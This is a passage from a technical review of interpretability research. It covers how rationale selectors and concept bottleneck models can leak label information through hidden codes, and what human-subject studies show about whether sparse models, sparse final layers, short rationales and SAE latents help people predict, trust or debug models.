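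They also tried an "introspective" selector, which first predicts the label from the whole text and then chooses words to justify it. This makes coding especially easy. With about eight words per rationale, the accuracies on single-aspect beer reviews were:

| Model | From the chosen words | From the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same with a third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
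| Introspective selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with a third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A model given the whole text reached 87.1%. Without the third network, the introspective selector's rationales predicted almost exactly as well, even though the words it left out still contained nearly all the evidence. It would have ranked first in the table if the models had been judged by prediction alone.

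The third network helps, but the left-out words still gave 73.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this may be unavoidable, since a review can contain more clues than fit into eight words. Two evaluators who read only the left-out words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time for the introspective model with a third network, compared with 63.5% for the model of Lei and colleagues.

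Even if the text left out of the rationale is uninformative, the predictor may not use the evidence in the rationale. The selector could include every telling phrase, plus a full stop only when the review is positive. The predictor could then rely on the full stop and ignore the phrases. Yu and colleagues' length penalty is zero below a set limit, so including the extra full stop would often not increase the penalty.

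### Penalising information

If information is the problem, the penalty could apply to information instead of length. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) select whole sentences and set in advance the share π they expect to keep. The penalty measures how far the selector's probability for each sentence departs from π. If π is 0.2, including a sentence with certainty adds log₂(1/0.2) = 2.3 bits to the penalty, and excluding one with certainty adds log₂(1/0.8) = 0.3 bits. Selecting 4 sentences out of 20 with certainty therefore gives a penalty of about 14.4 bits.

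This does penalize the choice of sentences, which L0 doesn't. But the penalty is the same for four informative sentences as for four chosen to encode the label, and a simpler code incurs a much smaller penalty. Suppose the selector includes the first sentence only in positive reviews and includes each of the remaining sentences at random, with a probability of 20%. The penalty is then 2.3 bits for a positive review and 0.3 for a negative one, and the predictor can read the label from whether the first sentence is present. Paranjape and colleagues warn that the penalty needn't remove information about the text. A mask that always keeps everything doesn't depend on the text, so they keep π below 0.5.

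They compared this penalty with an L0 penalty that stops at the same target share. They also tried supervision in place of a penalty, using passages that people had marked in 25% of the training texts. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the task score and the second is the score for agreement with human-marked passages, both out of 100. The agreement score is lenient, counting an overlap of 10% as a match.

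| Task | Whole text, task only | L0 penalty | Information penalty | Human rationales for 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 89.5 | 83.3 / 44.9 | 84.7 / 45.5 | 88.8 / 66.6 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 66.8 | 61.7 / 21.8 | 62.1 / 24.3 | 66.4 / 54.4 |
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 81.8 / 34.4 | 84.0 / 39.6 | 85.4 / 43.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 65.6 | 63.7 / 14.3 | 65.2 / 16.5 | 63.4 / 32.3 |
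| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 52.1 | 44.7 / 8.0 | 46.3 / 10.0 | 46.7 / 13.3 |

The information penalty improved both scores on every task, but often only slightly. It also came much closer to the target length. On BoolQ, where the target was 20% of the sentences, the L0 version kept 4% and the information version kept 22%. Human rationales raised agreement far more, but they require people to mark passages, and they made predictions on BoolQ slightly worse.

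Higher agreement with human choices is indirect evidence against codes, since a selector that mostly signals by position would be unlikely to pick the passages people pick. But a selector can mostly match human choices and still vary them slightly to signal the label. Chrysostomou and Aletras chose not to use human judgements to measure faithfulness, citing earlier findings that how sensible a rationale looks doesn't correlate with how faithful it is.

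An honest rationale can show readers why a model made a mistake. One model classified a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* as positive, and its rationale contained praise for the first *Babe* film. A rationale consisting only of a full stop would not have revealed the source of the error.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) traces degeneration to spurious correlations that can arise even in clean datasets. For example, if every review contains a full stop, its presence doesn't help predict sentiment. But if a selector happens to include full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, they do predict the label within the rationales. The predictor learns this correlation, which rewards the selector for strengthening it. The paper considers FR the most effective of the earlier remedies. FR makes the selector and predictor share the part that turns words into vectors,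 so that each constrains the other.

### The same leak in concept models

A concept bottleneck model uses a few named concepts in place of a rationale's few words. One network estimates, for example, whether a bird has a hooked beak or a red breast, and a second predicts the species from those estimates alone. The explanation looks even better than a rationale because people chose the concepts and their names.

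The estimates are usually graded, however, so they can carry information beyond the concept. Suppose two species both have hooked beaks. If the first network gives 0.90 for one and 0.93 for the other, both values correctly indicate a hooked beak, but the second network can use the difference to tell the species apart. The concept loss hardly discourages this. With cross-entropy, it is 0.105 for the first value and 0.073 for the second. A value with two decimal places can carry up to 6.7 bits, about as much as the choice of one word from 100, while a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit.

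Researchers call this concept leakage. It can happen even if the concept network is trained first and then fixed, so that the two networks can't develop a code together. An estimate of 0.6 may still reflect a bird's pose or surroundings, and the second network can use whatever part of that information predicts the species.

Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information they can carry, but may lower accuracy if the listed concepts aren't enough to determine the species. Another check is to replace the estimates with the correct answers. A model that used only the concepts should then do at least as well as before, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model was using something else.

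## Do people understand more when they are shown fewer parts?

Most of the tests described so far used a language model as the judge, or asked people only whether a part had a clear theme. In other experiments, people used a sparse model or a short explanation for tasks such as predicting a model's output, deciding how far to follow it, or noticing when it is wrong. Fewer parts help with some of these tasks but not others. The results also depend on whether the model itself has few parts or the explanation shows only a few of many.

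### Predicting a model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance and 3,800 participants in total. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the model's estimate.

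Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight facts about each. On ordinary apartments, the two versions of the model also gave the same estimates after rounding, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed the model's estimate before they saw it. Those who were shown two coefficients came closest, and those who were shown eight did worst, behind even people who were shown none. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results. The researchers had predicted that two coefficients would be easiest, but they noticed the poor guesses with eight only when they looked back at the data.

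This is good evidence that a small model is easier to simulate. With two coefficients, a person can estimate the price using two multiplications and a little addition. With eight, few people would do the sum in their heads. One of the eight coefficients was also confusing because it lowered the price for each additional room.

Other things besides length can make an explanation hard to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity. The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those left out had failed the practice questions. Participants read rules about imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rules recommended food in one setting and medicine in the other. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien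 that is grumpy on a rainy day.

Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether a changed observation would affect the answer. The researchers then estimated how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's result | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
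| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, and the effects of length were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. A new concept was a combination of conditions that participants had to evaluate before applying the rules, and each one added about as much time as five or six extra lines. Lage and colleagues had expected people to be faster when the explanation named and defined such a concept separately, but they were 8 to 13 seconds slower than when it stated the conditions wherever they applied.

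This matters for sparse codes because each entry is a concept the reader has to learn. A list of ten unfamiliar latents may take longer to use than a longer list of familiar inputs. But the comparison is inexact, because the aliens' concepts were arbitrary, whereas a latent labelled "Korean text" refers to something the reader already knows.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. Someone with a deadline might make more mistakes instead.

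### A sparse final layer

People can read rules and small regressions in full, but not an image classifier. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made only the classifier's final layer sparse. This layer gives each class a score, a weighted sum of the outputs of the units before it. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 of these units. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the final layer has about two million weights.

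Wong and colleagues left the rest of the trained network unchanged and fitted new weights for this layer using a penalty called the elastic net:

λ[α‖β‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂²]

Here β is the list of weights, ‖β‖₂² is the sum of their squares, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. The L1 part sets weak weights to zero, as in the lasso. The squared part matters when several units carry the same information.

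Suppose two identical units must have weights that sum to 1. Their L1 norm is 1 whether one unit has all the weight or each has half, so the lasso penalizes both solutions equally. The elastic net also penalizes half the sum of squares, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so it divides the weight equally. Keeping both units makes the layer slightly less sparse, but the choice of units is no longer arbitrary.

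The researchers fitted the layer at many values of λ. For most of their tests, they chose the sparsest version whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%, and they report that 20 to 30 units per class are enough for an accurate layer. Accuracy fell further on a collection of ten kinds of places, from 83.3% to 77.4%. The accuracy of a classifier for insulting comments rose from 72.7% to 77.1%.

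An easier way to get a short explanation would be to keep the ordinary layer and show only its largest weights. To find out how much this leaves out, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy using only the units with the largest weights, and then using only the others. They kept ten units for photographs and five for a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative:

| Final layer | All units | Largest weights only | All the others |
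|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Photographs, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentences, ordinary | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentences, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on the sentences. The five largest weights in the ordinary layer did little better than that on their own, and the layer worked almost as well without them. Someone who read only those five would have learned very little about how the classifier decides. The sparse layer's accuracy came entirely from its five largest weights.

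Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could use such a list to predict what the model would do. They showed participants on Mechanical Turk five units that the layer used to recognise some class, without naming the class. Each unit appeared as an artificial image that strongly activates it, together with its weight. Participants chose which of three photographs the model would rate most likely to belong to the class. Across about 1,000 tasks for each layer, they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one. Guessing would give 33.3%. When the correct answer was a photograph from a different class, they were right 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer.

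Both groups saw five units. The sparse layer used 39 units for an average class, so five was about an eighth of them, while the ordinary layer used all 2,048. The experiment therefore shows that a short list is more useful when the layer uses few units, not that people understand more when they see fewer.

The researchers also made the conditions favourable by using a network trained to resist deliberately altered images, because the units of ordinary networks often produce pictures that people can't make sense of. Even so, participants were wrong more than a third of the time. This network was also less accurate than ordinary ones, and the sparse layer lowered its accuracy further, from about 61% to 58%.

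In a separate test, participants looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same unit, and described what the photographs had in common. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Both layers draw on the same 2,048 units, so the penalty had favoured units that people could already describe more easily, rather than making any unit clearer.

### When a rationale is too short

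A rationale also shows people only a small part of the whole, in this case a text. Shen and colleagues built LimitedInk, which lets researchers set the share of words a rationale keeps, and used it to produce rationales of five lengths for 100 film reviews. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw only the selected words and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. The researchers scored these guesses against the model's classifications. For comparison, participants also saw random selections of the same length. Each person saw each review only once, so nobody could piece together the full text from different selections.

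For negative reviews, participants had these F1 scores:

| Share of words shown | LimitedInk's selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With 10% of the words, overall accuracy was 0.61 for LimitedInk and 0.63 for random words. Each figure is based on roughly 580 judgements, so the 0.02 difference could easily be chance. We can conclude that the shortest rationales were no more useful than random words, but not that they were worse. The benefit of adding words levelled off at about 40% of the text, while most earlier work on the same reviews had used rationales of 10% to 30%.

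One reason may be that short selections lose their context. In an example from the paper, a method that judges each word separately selects "life affirming" but omits the "not" before it. The model might still classify the review correctly using other cues, but a reader would be misled.

Shen and colleagues asked participants about the reviewer's opinion, not the model's answer, and used only reviews that the model had classified correctly. A participant could therefore do well without knowing anything about the model. The scores measure how well the selected words convey the review. To test whether the words also reveal the model's behaviour, researchers would need to ask participants what the model answered and include reviews it got wrong.

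### Deciding whom to follow

Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily make people use it better. After guessing the model's estimate, participants in the apartment experiments saw its actual estimate and then gave their own. The model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better to copy it. But people who saw the two-input model with its coefficients followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without them. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference had no visible effect on their estimates, and it didn't appear in the second experiment.

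People might end up close to the model's estimate because they already agreed with it. In a third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore asked 1,000 people to guess a price before they had heard of the model, then let them revise the guess after seeing the model's estimate. Someone who guesses $800,000, sees an estimate of $1.2 million and changes the guess to $1 million has moved half the distance. On this measure too, the researchers found no significant difference between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Attributing the hidden model's estimates to a human expert made no significant difference either.

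In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the Los Angeles model was less accurate. Participants saw a bar chart of each model's most important inputs, with 1 to 19 bars.

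The researchers found no evidence that the number of bars mattered. They estimated that it changed the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If that is the change for each additional bar, the interval doesn't rule out a large effect, because going from 1 bar to 19 could move a person from 50% correct to anywhere between about 37% and 75%.

The charts may also have contained too little information for their length to matter. People who saw the coefficients of a lasso model were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% for those who saw random bars and 61.6% for those who saw the output of SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random bars often chose the model with the smaller error on the example they were shown, which would have been right slightly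 more than half the time.

### Finding mistakes

To test whether people notice a model's errors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The regression adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. The number of inputs made little difference.

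The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, where participants looked at every apartment before they saw the model, visible coefficients did no detectable harm. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the explanation directly by warning some of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible coefficients again led to worse estimates among participants who saw no warning, but the difference was no longer significant among those who did.

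Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe the problem as information overload. But the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, so even a very short explanation was enough to cause it. Alternatively, the coefficients may have made the high estimate seem justified, since participants could see exactly where it came from. A warning would help in that case too. Either way, shortening the model's explanation would probably not have solved the problem.

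The same coefficients did help the researchers find a mistake. They designed the misleading apartment after noticing how much the regression would add for extra bathrooms. A visible model may therefore be more useful for finding its general weaknesses than for judging one case after another.

Wong and colleagues used much the same method to find a weakness in Debiased-BERT, a language model for detecting toxic comments. Its developers had tried to stop it from treating words for religions, nationalities and other identity groups as signs of toxicity. The researchers gave it a sparse final layer and listed the words that most affected each remaining unit. Judging by these lists, the model now seemed to treat identity words as evidence against toxicity. When the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, the sparse version changed its answer to "not toxic" 74.4% of the time.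 The original version classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as not toxic, so the flaw wasn't just a product of the sparse layer.

This is a practical success, because the flaw was much harder to see in the original layer. However, the people who found it had also developed the method, and they didn't test whether others would find it.

The researchers did test whether people could explain known errors. Over 30% of the sparse layer's mistakes on ImageNet disappeared when the researchers set a single unit to zero. Participants who didn't know the correct or predicted class said this unit's pattern was present in the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random unit. So people could often see what had caused a mistake, although the experiment didn't compare the sparse layer with an ordinary one.

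An explanation can also be too sparse to show the mistake someone is looking for. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compares two people who need to understand a model that makes loan recommendations. A rejected applicant may want to know only the few factors that mattered most. An employee checking whether the model illegally used gender needs to see even a small effect, and a sparsity penalty tends to remove small effects first.

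Nofshin and colleagues simulated users with a computer program, then tested its predictions on real people. Faithfulness mattered most for finding forbidden inputs and predicting the model's output, while robustness mattered more for questions about what would happen if an input changed. In the simulations, how much sparsity mattered depended on how much mental effort a user could spend, and the researchers report that the tests on real people confirmed this. The simulated users matched the best-performing participants most closely, so they may be a poor guide to how other people use explanations.

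### Can people use SAE latents?

Experiments that measure the decisions people make using SAE latents are hard to find. In the rating and intruder studies, people judged whether a latent had a recognisable theme but did not use it for anything else. The main readers of the sparse circuits for Python code were the researchers who found them.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) reports a small pilot study of SAEfarer, a tool for exploring a text classifier through the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The classifier sorts news articles into four topics. The SAE has 6,144 latents, eight of which are active on each token. Users can rank the latents by how often the classifier misclassifies the articles that activate them, then read examples.

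Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs spent half an hour exploring the classifier. They found the rankings helpful but couldn't interpret some latents, and they wanted to read whole articles instead of short extracts. When a latent was associated with many errors, the extracts sometimes made the classifier's answer look reasonable, and the students couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. Copying an extract into the tool didn't always reproduce the latent's activity, because that activity can depend on words outside the extract. One student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

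Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to know whether the tool was usable and how to improve it. They had no comparison group and did not measure whether the students reached correct conclusions about the classifier, so we can't tell from the study whether latents improve people's decisions.

Most of the students asked to see every latent active on a given text, which suggests a problem that L0 does not show because it counts active latents per token. With eight active on each token, a 50-token article could activate as many as 400 different latents.
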